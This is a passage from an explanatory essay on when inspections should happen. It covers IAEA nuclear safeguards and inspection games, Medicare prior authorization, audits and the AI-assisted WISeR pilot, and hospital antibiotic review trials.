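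Whether taxpayers can change course depends partly on timing. Almost a quarter of the UK's random audits began more than 12 months after the person had filed, and Advani and colleagues estimate that more than half of those audited had filed their next return before they knew the result, so any error they were repeating was already in that return. This probably explains why the effect on reported tax peaked two years after the audited year instead of one.

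## Timely inspection in nuclear safeguards

A tax audit can usually come late and still be useful, but nuclear inspectors have a deadline. If a government takes plutonium from a civilian plant to make a bomb, the inspectors have to notice before the bomb is ready.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), they look for *diversion*, meaning the removal of declared material for weapons or unknown purposes, and for secret production at declared sites. They also look for undeclared material anywhere else in the country.

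Most of the inspectors' work is auditing rather than approving actions in advance, even though the maximum harm, a nuclear explosion, cannot be undone. An audit can be enough because time passes between the violation and the harm. A government that takes plutonium out of a store still has to turn it into metal parts and build a weapon, and other governments can respond in the meantime. That interval is the recovery window, and an audit that finds the diversion early enough can still prevent the harm.

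### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around two measures. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a government might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *Conversion time* is how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

Both depend on the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need, and *enrichment* raises that share. At 20% or more, the IAEA classes the uranium as highly enriched. The IAEA's 2001 glossary also gives *timeliness goals*, the target times for detecting a diversion:

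| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as an oxide or other unused compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

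The conversion times pessimistically assume that the government already has the factories it needs, has practised with dummy materials, and has built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The times leave out transport and final assembly.

The longest safe interval between inspections follows from the time a violator needs. In the worst case, the diversion happens just after the inspectors leave. If they return after *L* days, take *A* days to analyse their measurements, and governments need *R* days to respond, the response comes in time only if

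*L* + *A* + *R* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the time from diversion to a finished weapon. If *T* is 90 days, analysis takes 10 and a response takes 20, inspectors must come at least every 60 days.

The IAEA's detection goals do not always leave time to respond before diverted material could be made into weapon components. The 2001 glossary says only that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time, and the one-month goal for plutonium metal is longer than the 7–10 days a prepared government would need to convert it. The risk is smaller than this gap suggests if few governments are that well prepared. The goals can also be longer in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

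### How many containers to check

The significant quantity also determines the sample size. A factory inspector has to worry about an unknown rate of defects, but a nuclear inspector can ask how many containers a violator would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. If a store has *N* containers and the violator must empty at least *D* of them, the IAEA's formula for the sample is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

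where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A violator must empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four have to check 44 containers. For a 50% chance they need 16, and for a 20% chance they need 6. The IAEA commonly uses all three levels.

The violator could instead take 80 grams from every container. Checking three containers would then be enough for a 90% chance of detecting the theft, but only if the inspectors' instruments can reliably detect a 4% shortage. Inspectors therefore split the sample, using quick tests on many containers and precise measurements on a few.

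Bigger samples don't help when the problem is measurement error. In a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what is left. Suppose the measurement errors in that balance have a standard deviation of 10 kg, and inspectors accept a 1% chance of a false alarm. They will then raise an alarm only if more than about 23 kg seems to be missing. If someone has taken 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 6%.

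### When inspection deters a violator

Game theorists study how often inspectors need to visit by treating the inspector and the government as players trying to anticipate each other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, which began with arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

In the simplest game, the government gains *b* from an undetected violation and loses *c* if caught, and an inspection always detects a violation. If the inspector comes with probability *p*, the government's expected gain from violating is

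(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*.

This is zero or less when *p* is at least *b*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss equals the gain, the inspector has to come half the time. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% of the time is enough. The same calculation applies to the taxpayer's gamble, with a gain of $1.

The inspector also chooses whether to inspect. If the government always complied, inspecting would waste money, but if the inspector never came, the government would violate. When both choose at the same time, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. Suppose an inspection costs *k* and catching a violation saves *d*. The government then violates with probability *k*/*d*, which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not. This probability doesn't depend on the penalty *c*, so a heavier penalty leaves the rate of violation unchanged, though it leads to fewer inspections.

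The result is different if the inspector can make a binding, public commitment to an inspection rate. A rate just above *b*/(*b* + *c*) then makes compliance the government's best choice every time. The survey calls this *leadership*. The inspector keeps the dates secret and must go on paying for inspections that find nothing.

### A few inspections spread over many months

Inspectors usually have a limited number of visits, and the government being inspected can count them. Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem in the early 1960s. Von Stengel generalised the solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

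Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and a violator gains 1 if successful and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always comes in February, the violator can act safely in January. If the inspector comes in January with probability *p*, violating in January gains 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting gains *p* on average, because a January visit leaves February free. If there is no January visit, the inspector is certain to come in February, so the violator complies and gains nothing. Both choices gain 1/3 on average when *p* is 1/3. Choosing the month by coin toss would be worse for the inspector, since the violator could wait and gain 1/2 on average.

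With *m* inspections over *n* months, and a loss *a* times as large as the gain, the violator's average gain is

C(*n* − 1, *m*) / Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *i* = *m*,

as a share of what an undetected violation is worth. Over a year this gives:

| Inspections in 12 months | Average gain if the loss equals the gain | Average gain if the loss is nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|
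| 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Six inspections in twelve months is a rate of 50%, which was enough to deter the violator in the simple game with equal stakes. Here the violator still gains 0.18, because it can watch the inspector use up the six visits. If the inspector instead tossed a coin each month to decide whether to visit, that gain would fall to zero with the same average number of visits. But about 39% of years would require more than six visits, so the inspector would need spare capacity.

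A government might also steal material in several small thefts until it has enough for a bomb. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many months and inspections remain, as long as the penalty stays in proportion to the gain. The inspector can therefore follow this schedule without knowing how many thefts have already succeeded.

In Dresher's game, an inspector can catch a violation only in the month it happens. Stolen plutonium usually stays missing, so a later inspection can still detect the theft, but perhaps too late to matter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) therefore adds a "critical time" to the game, within which the inspector must detect the violation. It also allows for false alarms, which harm both players.

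### Arriving at short notice

Under the standard agreement, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. With enough warning, a government could borrow material from another plant to cover a shortage until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at about the same time or making some visits unannounced.

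The IAEA developed *short notice random inspections* for factories that make reactor fuel. The operator sends production and shipping data to an electronic mailbox almost as soon as events happen, before knowing whether inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive on a randomly chosen date and compare what they find at the factory with the data in the mailbox. Because the operator has already submitted the data, it can't adjust them to suit the visit. The glossary says that these inspections provide "100% verification coverage" of transfers within the country, which presumably means that inspectors could check any transfer, not that they check every one.

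### Controls that come first

Some safeguards begin before a facility is built. A government must give the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and further details as the design develops. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to take measurements and install equipment, and inspectors later check that the building matches it. This helps the IAEA prepare for later audits but doesn't let it veto construction.

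Export controls are closer to approval in advance. Two groups of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have agreed on lists of sensitive materials and equipment. The IAEA belongs to neither group, but their guidelines make exports of the listed nuclear items conditional on IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. National governments apply the guidelines when they decide on export licences. Refusing a licence can also make later inspections more useful, because a government without the right equipment needs longer to build a bomb, so inspectors have more time to detect a diversion.

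Inspectors sometimes also need to finish a check before the operator takes a particular step. For example, once an operator welds a canister of used fuel shut for long-term storage, its contents are hard to verify. The IAEA describes a system that compares the operator's declarations with data from its own instruments and notifies the operator when the records are complete and consistent. The operator may then weld the canister.

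### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms so that, if nothing has moved, they can rely on earlier measurements instead of measuring everything again on every visit. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*, which it has lost in Iran.

Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to them since. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. This uranium is enriched to as much as 60%, and if all of it were at that level, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

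Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, they had not verified Iran's for 17 months. The longest conversion time for unused highly enriched uranium is three weeks.

That doesn't mean Iran has built a bomb. The conversion times assume working factories, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged many of Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran says its programme is peaceful. But the IAEA can't say how much of the uranium is left or where it is.

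The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The Associated Press reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors see the design plans either, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

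A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but its reactor uses Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%.

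In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. It also raised concerns about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

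If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever Iran shows them. If they find less than 440.9 kg, they may struggle to tell whether the rest is under rubble, dispersed by the bombing or hidden elsewhere. Sampling more of the remaining containers won't show which of these happened.

### Hidden sites and open violations

Sampling formulas apply only to material on the inspectors' list. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme during the years they were checking its declared sites. The IAEA had concentrated on whether countries' declarations were correct, and afterward it gave more attention to whether they were complete. Since 1997 it has offered countries an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material. Both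 methods improve the chance of finding a hidden plant, but nobody can calculate that chance as they can for 100 known containers.

Detection also has to lead to a response. Suppose governments respond to a detected violation with probability *r*, and otherwise the violator keeps its gain. The violator is deterred only if *pr*, instead of *p*, reaches *b*/(*b* + *c*). If gain and loss are equal and governments respond half the time, inspectors would have to catch every violation. In Iran the loss of access was obvious at once, and the 2001 glossary treats refusal of access as a possible sign of diversion. Seventeen months later, other governments still had not restored the inspectors' access.

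*b* and *c* are also guesses. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". A government that believes it needs a bomb to survive may value one so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it, even if detection were certain. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning and did not prevent the test.

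## Prior authorization and review after payment in health insurance

Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can only report a violation, a health insurer can refuse to pay. US insurers make some of these decisions before treatment, some after treatment but before payment, and some after they have already paid. The best evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly and uses private contractors to process the bills. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage.

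### Who loses when the insurer refuses

Under *prior authorization*, a doctor who wants to prescribe an expensive drug first sends the insurer a form explaining why the patient needs it. The insurer generally answers within one to five working days, according to Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*. If the insurer refuses, the patient can pay the full price, go without, or wait while the doctor applies again.

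The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also uses *pre-claim review*. CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) explains that the provider can begin or even finish treatment before requesting review, but must request it before sending the final bill. In *prepayment review*, a reviewer reads the medical records after the provider sends the bill but before the insurer pays. In *postpayment* or *retrospective* review, the insurer has already paid and may demand the money back.

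| Type of review | What has already happened | Who usually bears the loss from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Nothing | The patient, who waits, pays or goes without |
| Pre-claim review | Treatment may have started | The provider, for any care already given |
| Prepayment review | Treatment and billing | The provider, who doesn't get paid |
| Postpayment review | Treatment, billing and payment | The provider, who has to repay |

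The timing of review therefore matters most when the reviewer is wrong. A successful appeal can get a provider the money after a payment review, but it can't undo the delay in treatment for a patient who was denied prior authorization.

Insurers mostly require prior authorization for separate items such as drugs, scans and planned operations. A hospital stay combines many services, and waiting for approval of each one would disrupt care, so insurers tend to review stays afterward.

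### Drug plans that Medicare assigned at random

Private plans provide Medicare's drug coverage, and each plan decides which drugs need authorization. People with low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs, and if they don't choose a plan, Medicare often assigns them one at random. Brot and colleagues used this random assignment to compare people in the same region and year whose plans either restricted a particular drug or covered it without restrictions.

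A restriction reduced the number of people using the drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it kept from using the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took nothing from the same class. The alternatives were much cheaper, so spending on them offset only 13.5% of what the plans saved on the restricted drugs.

The researchers estimate that the restrictions in force between 2007 and 2015 saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, while the paperwork cost doctors and insurers about $10. The paperwork figure is less certain because the researchers took the cost of each application from earlier studies. Part of the saving occurs without any refusal, since a doctor who doubts that a drug is worth the trouble may never apply.

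The savings depend on restricting only some drugs. If plans required authorization for every drug, the paperwork would cost more than the restrictions saved. This fits Deming's rule for factories, which says that checking items is worth the cost only if they are faulty often enough or expensive enough.

It is less clear whether patients lost more than the plans saved. The researchers valued the missing drugs by looking at how much more people used when the subsidy cut the drugs' price to almost zero. The loss was about $56 per person per year if the people who went without were those who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they were a random group. The policy is therefore good only if plans can use the forms to identify the patients who need the drug. The health data don't settle this, because they are compatible with both serious harm and real improvement.

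### Auditing hospital stays after payment

Medicare's largest audit programme hires private firms to read the records of past hospital stays. If a firm decides that a patient didn't need to be admitted, Medicare takes back the payment and the firm earns a fee based on the amount. At the programme's peak, the audits covered 4% of admissions and recovered 1% of Medicare's payments for hospital stays.

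*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared neighbouring hospitals before and after Medicare's audit programme expanded in 2011. The hospitals had different audit firms, some much more aggressive than others. Where the share of audited admissions rose by one percentage point, admissions fell by 2%. Every dollar Medicare spent on audits saved it $24–29. About 90% of the savings came from deterrence, as hospitals admitted fewer patients, and about 10% from money the auditors recovered. Policymakers had counted only the recovered money, so they had greatly underestimated the programme's savings.

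Fewer admissions are a benefit only if the patients could safely go home. Shi tested this with a 2013 rule that barred audits of stays that crossed two midnights, counting from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 11:55 p.m. crossed two midnights after just over 24 hours, while one who arrived at 12:05 a.m. needed almost 48. The later patient was more likely to be audited, although the two were otherwise much alike.

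Hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the people who arrived after midnight. Admissions fell by as much as 25% among patients of middling severity, yet even these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. That is reassuring, but the data would not show whether a patient got worse at home without returning.

Hospitals spent $178–218 on administration for every $1,000 that the audits saved Medicare, which works out to roughly $4 to $6 for each dollar Medicare spent on auditing. Most of this was a one-time expense in 2011. Many hospitals bought software that compares a patient's record with Medicare's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit. Auditing after payment thus led hospitals to add their own check before admission, and admissions stayed lower even after Medicare cut back the audits.

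### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Patients with failed kidneys typically go to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if no other transport is safe, but some companies carried patients who didn't qualify. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million scheduled ambulance rides to and from dialysis.

The government mainly fought fraud through "pay and chase", paying the bills and later suing companies that had cheated. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Taxis*, found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over about 25 years. In December 2014 Medicare began to introduce prior authorization in some states, requiring ambulance companies there to submit proof of a patient's medical need. The researchers compared areas that got lawsuits or the new rule at different times and found that prior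 authorization immediately and lastingly reduced rides by 68%, much more than either type of lawsuit did.

The researchers found no evidence that patients missed dialysis or became sicker. Many ambulance companies left the market. According to CMS, Medicare's national spending on regular non-emergency ambulance transport fell from $388 million in the six months before the programme began to $81 million in the six months to September 2024, by which time the programme had reached the whole country. Those totals have no comparison group, so the 68% is the better estimate of the programme's effect.

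Shi found that checking after payment worked well for hospitals, whereas Eliason and colleagues found that it worked badly for ambulance companies. Differences between the two kinds of business explain much of this. A hospital has assets and expects to deal with Medicare's auditors for decades. The owners of an ambulance company can take the money and close the company, as people who sell false tax invoices do with shell companies. Eliason and colleagues blame the failure of litigation on this limited liability and on the low chance of detection. Also, many needless admissions are honest misjudgements that better software can prevent, while someone who bills for an ambulance that a patient plainly doesn't need usually knows the ride is unnecessary.

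The amount of checking differed too. Auditors read up to 4% of hospital admissions, while prosecutors and whistleblowers brought 69 ambulance cases in a period with tens of millions of rides. Prior authorization came earlier than a lawsuit and also covered every regular passenger, so the study can't separate the effects of timing and coverage. It also doesn't show how well a 4% audit of ambulance bills would have worked.

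An ambulance company can also skip authorization, and a contractor then reviews its bills before paying them. In fiscal year 2024, contractors refused 14,268 of the 23,622 billed items reviewed this way, and 84% of those refusals were because the company sent no records. When a company may disappear, Medicare mainly needs to hold the money until someone has checked the bill, which can happen after the patient has travelled.

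### Home health agencies that choose their own review

Home health agencies send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services* estimates that 6.7% of Medicare's payments to them in 2024 were improper, mostly because the records were incomplete. In Florida, Illinois, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas, each agency can choose when Medicare checks its work:

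1. The agency picks either pre-claim review or postpayment review, and the contractor checks all of its cases.
2. After six months, the contractor calculates the share it approved. An agency below 90% stays under full review.
3. An agency that reaches 90%, on at least 10 cases, can switch to a spot check of 5% of its bills. It can also stay with pre-claim review, or let the contractor review a random sample of its paid bills.

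This resembles Dodge's plan for production lines, in which an inspector checks every item until many in a row are good and then checks only a fraction. The home health version is less strict, since one case in ten is allowed to fail.

Under pre-claim review, the contractor's nurses answer requests within ten days. If they refuse a request, they explain what is missing, and the agency can resubmit it as often as it likes while continuing to treat the patient. An agency that chose this option but bills without requesting review loses 25% of the payment even if the care was justified, and it can't charge the patient for the difference.

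In fiscal year 2024 the contractor approved 97% of about 1.85 million pre-claim requests. When it reviewed bills instead, it approved 84.4% of about 49,000. This difference doesn't show that pre-claim review makes agencies more accurate, because agencies chose their own type of review. Those that made no choice went into postpayment review by default, so that group may include more disorganised agencies. An agency can also fix and resubmit a refused pre-claim request, which can then count as an approval. CMS would have to assign agencies to a type of review at random to measure the effect of timing.

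The appeal figures are just as easy to misread. CMS counted 66,096 denials, of which agencies appealed 4,695, or 7%. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, points out that agencies won 51.6% of these appeals at the first level, up from 35.4% the year before. The most common reason for a reversal was that the agency supplied documents it had left out the first time, so reviewers had often judged the incomplete file correctly even though the patient qualified for coverage. A separate contractor re-examined 697 of the reviewers' decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them.

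The appeal rate is low partly because CMS counts refused pre-claim requests as denials, and an agency can resubmit those instead of appealing. CMS's totals imply that 58,452 of the denials were of this kind. Only 7,644 were bills that the contractor had refused on review.

Agencies seem to prefer pre-claim review. In 2024, 64% used it, 19% used full postpayment review and 11% had moved to the 5% spot check. Some of those in pre-claim review hadn't qualified for a lighter option, but many probably had, since the overall approval rate was 97%. Early approval gives agencies some assurance of payment, whereas after an audit they can have to repay money they have already spent on wages. In a similar CMS scheme for rehabilitation hospitals, 14 of the 16 eligible hospitals in Alabama chose pre-claim review in the second round, 7 of them permanently, and the other 2 chose the spot check.

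CMS estimates that it spends $98.4 million a year on reviews in the six states and that the paperwork costs home health agencies another $33.8 million. Together, these costs equal nearly 3% of the roughly $4.7 billion that Medicare paid for home health care in those states in fiscal year 2024. Medicare's payments have fallen from $3.0 billion per half-year in 2018 to $2.3 billion, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the reviews, because CMS gives no comparison with other states and the pandemic came in between.

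According to CMS's *Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services (RCD)*, the scheme will apply in California to billing periods that begin on or after 18 January 2027, if the government approves the revised paperwork. Agencies there have until 16 December 2026 to choose a type of review, and postpayment review is again the default.

### AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before providing a service. Healthcare Dive reports that the program received about 625,000 prior authorization requests in 2024, or 0.02 per enrollee. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 41 types of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain,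 according to Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

CMS hired companies, mostly technology firms, to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI. Only a licensed clinician can make the final decision to refuse a request. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that a doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Doctors who treat first risk not being paid, so many probably ask first and wait.

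Neprash and Barnett, who study health policy, compared the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises their results:

| Service | Overall change relative to other states | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −15% | −21% | −9% |
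| Other targeted services | about −20% | −21% | −18% |

Services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. Much of the gap in injections came from growth outside the pilot states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) cites raw figures from the study showing that injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% in the others.

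The effect on injections shrank by more than half in the second quarter. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have cleared early delays. If a backlog caused part of the first drop, some patients got their injections late rather than never. Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

One dispute is over how the companies are paid. CMS gives them a share of the spending they avert, while it pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of doing reviews. A company can therefore earn more by refusing more requests. The firms that audit hospital stays have a similar incentive, but their mistakes cost a hospital money, whereas a WISeR company's mistake can delay a patient's treatment. CMS has tried to limit the problem by adjusting the companies' pay for quality. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From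 Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS also withholds the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. This second measure protects only patients who appeal.

The launch also went badly. Hanson describes letters from CMS to four of the six companies, released after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. In February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The Ohio company was supposed to open its website for requests on 5 January but also missed an extended deadline of 5 February. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials in Washington. The New Jersey company accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, and the Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late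 start.

The letters show poor administration but not what happened to individual patients. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier release of about 1,000 pages that includes reports of patient harm. Federal health officials argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients quoted in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) described the trial as "horrendous".

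In May GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the WISeR pilot to Congress before it took effect. A Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed in July by 46 votes to 50. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Delayed care, abandoned care and the insurers' reply

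The clearest evidence of abandoned treatment is still the study by Brot and colleagues, in which half of the people who lost a restricted drug took no related drug instead. The figures on delay are rougher. Hanson cites an April 2026 survey in which 16 Washington State hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks under WISeR for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The hospital association that ran the survey represents the hospitals that have to do the paperwork, and it ran the survey during the pilot's difficult start.

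Private insurers make far more of these decisions. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total, according to Open Minds' *Medicare Advantage Plans Denied 4.1 Million Prior Authorization Requests In 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed about one denial in ten. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of appealed denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research group.

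The 80% figure doesn't show how many denials overall were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some reversals probably depend on new documents, as in home health. But about 330,000 requests succeeded, at least in part, only after an appeal, so those patients waited longer for care that their insurer eventually accepted. The other 90% of denials are harder to judge. Some patients didn't need the treatment, some paid for it themselves or got something else, and some gave up. When a patient gives up after a mistaken denial, there is no bill, so an audit of bills can't find the mistake.

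Insurers reply that most requests go through quickly. One insurer says in California Insider that it approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many instantly. This is compatible with the KFF figures, since a system can be fast for nearly everyone and still cause long delays for the few it refuses. The 95% figure depends on which requests the insurer counts as eligible.

In 2025 dozens of insurers voluntarily pledged to require authorization for fewer services by 2026 and to standardise electronic requests by 2027 (Undark, 2026). *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that a year later some of them chose not to sign an update to the pledge.

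## Antibiotics and radiotherapy plans reviewed before or after treatment begins

Hospital reviewers can change a patient's treatment, whereas an insurer's review determines who pays for it. Hospitals have made unusually direct comparisons of earlier and later reviews for antibiotics and radiotherapy. Later review improved antibiotic use at some hospitals, but radiotherapy departments corrected more plans when they reviewed them earlier.

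### Why hospitals restrict antibiotics

The more a hospital uses an antibiotic, the more likely bacteria are to become resistant to it. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 30–50% of antibiotic use is inappropriate. Most of these errors go unnoticed because a patient who gets an antibiotic unnecessarily rarely has a reason to complain, and much of the harm falls on later patients whose infections no longer respond to the drug.

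A serious infection needs treatment before anyone knows its cause, so hospitals can't just make antibiotics hard to get. A laboratory *culture*, which grows bacteria from a sample to identify them, may take two or three days. Until then, doctors often give a *broad-spectrum* drug, which works against many kinds of bacteria. Once the results arrive, they can switch to a narrower drug or stop.

Under *preauthorization*, a doctor needs approval from a pharmacist or infection specialist before giving a restricted antibiotic. Under later review, the doctor prescribes without approval. A specialist then reads the patient's record two or three days into treatment and recommends any changes, which the doctor can usually ignore. Hospitals call this "prospective audit" because treatment is still under way, even though the review follows the prescription.

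NEJM Journal Watch notes that review after treatment begins doesn't affect the first choice of drug. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warns that preauthorization can delay treatment and lead doctors to use more of the unrestricted antibiotics. A US guideline summary from Guideline Central lists the extra clinical data as an advantage of later review, and says doctors are more willing to accept advice based on those data.

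### A trial in which teams tried both systems

Tamma and colleagues compared preauthorization of antibiotics with post-prescription review at Johns Hopkins in 2013 and 2014, in a trial described in Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016). Two medical teams worked under preauthorization for four months while two others had post-prescription review, and then the teams swapped. The four teams admitted 5,379 patients in total.

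Patients on antibiotics received a median of 6 days of therapy under later review and 8 under preauthorization. The share of patients who got antibiotics was nearly the same, at 27% and 29%, so later review seems to have worked mainly by shortening treatment. At least two infection specialists also judged whether each patient's treatment broke the hospital's guidelines:

| | Breaches on day 1 | Breaches on day 3 |
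|---|---|---|
| Preauthorization | 34% | 41% |
| Later review | 57% | 36% |

Preauthorization gave patients better treatment at the start, but by day 3 more of them were on treatment that broke the guidelines than under later review. One likely reason is that a broad-spectrum drug approved on Monday may no longer be right on Wednesday, when the culture shows that a narrower one would work. Later review could take the culture result into account, but more than half of the patients under later review had already started on treatment that broke the guidelines. The figures don't show how many of those breaches put a patient in danger and how many just used a stronger drug than necessary.

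The study covered only four teams, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But antibiotic use began to fall in the first pair of teams when they moved to later review, and stopped falling in the second pair when they moved to preauthorization. Tamma and colleagues recommend using both systems, or giving priority to later review if a hospital doesn't have the resources for both.

### Four hospitals that refused to wait for approval

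Anderson and colleagues planned a similar trial at four community hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals rejected strict preauthorization. Hospital leaders believed that doctors didn't want restrictions, and would not adopt the system unless infection specialists were always available. The researchers therefore let doctors give the first dose before a pharmacist reviewed the prescription. Each hospital spent six months under this system and six under review at about 72 hours, and two hospitals started with each. The reviews covered vancomycin and two other kinds of broad-spectrum treatment.

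| | Review after the first dose | Review at about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture results available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Antibiotic judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Vancomycin judged inappropriate | 11.0% | 37.1% |
| Pharmacist advised stopping or narrowing treatment | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Pharmacist advised a different dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed none of the advice given | 20.8% | 31.0% |

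The pharmacists judged twice as many prescriptions inappropriate at 72 hours. Many of the drugs were probably reasonable when the doctor chose them and became unnecessary once the culture results arrived, so the increase doesn't show that the pharmacists were twice as good at spotting the same faults. Vancomycin fits this explanation, since doctors often start it in case the patient has a resistant infection and stop it if the culture shows otherwise. The pharmacists' opinions may also have affected the figures, because nobody checked their judgements.

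The last row of the table shows a drawback of waiting. Doctors were more likely to reject advice at 72 hours, even though it was based on more information. They may have been reluctant to change a treatment that seemed to be working, or they may have felt that stopping a drug was riskier than adjusting its dose.

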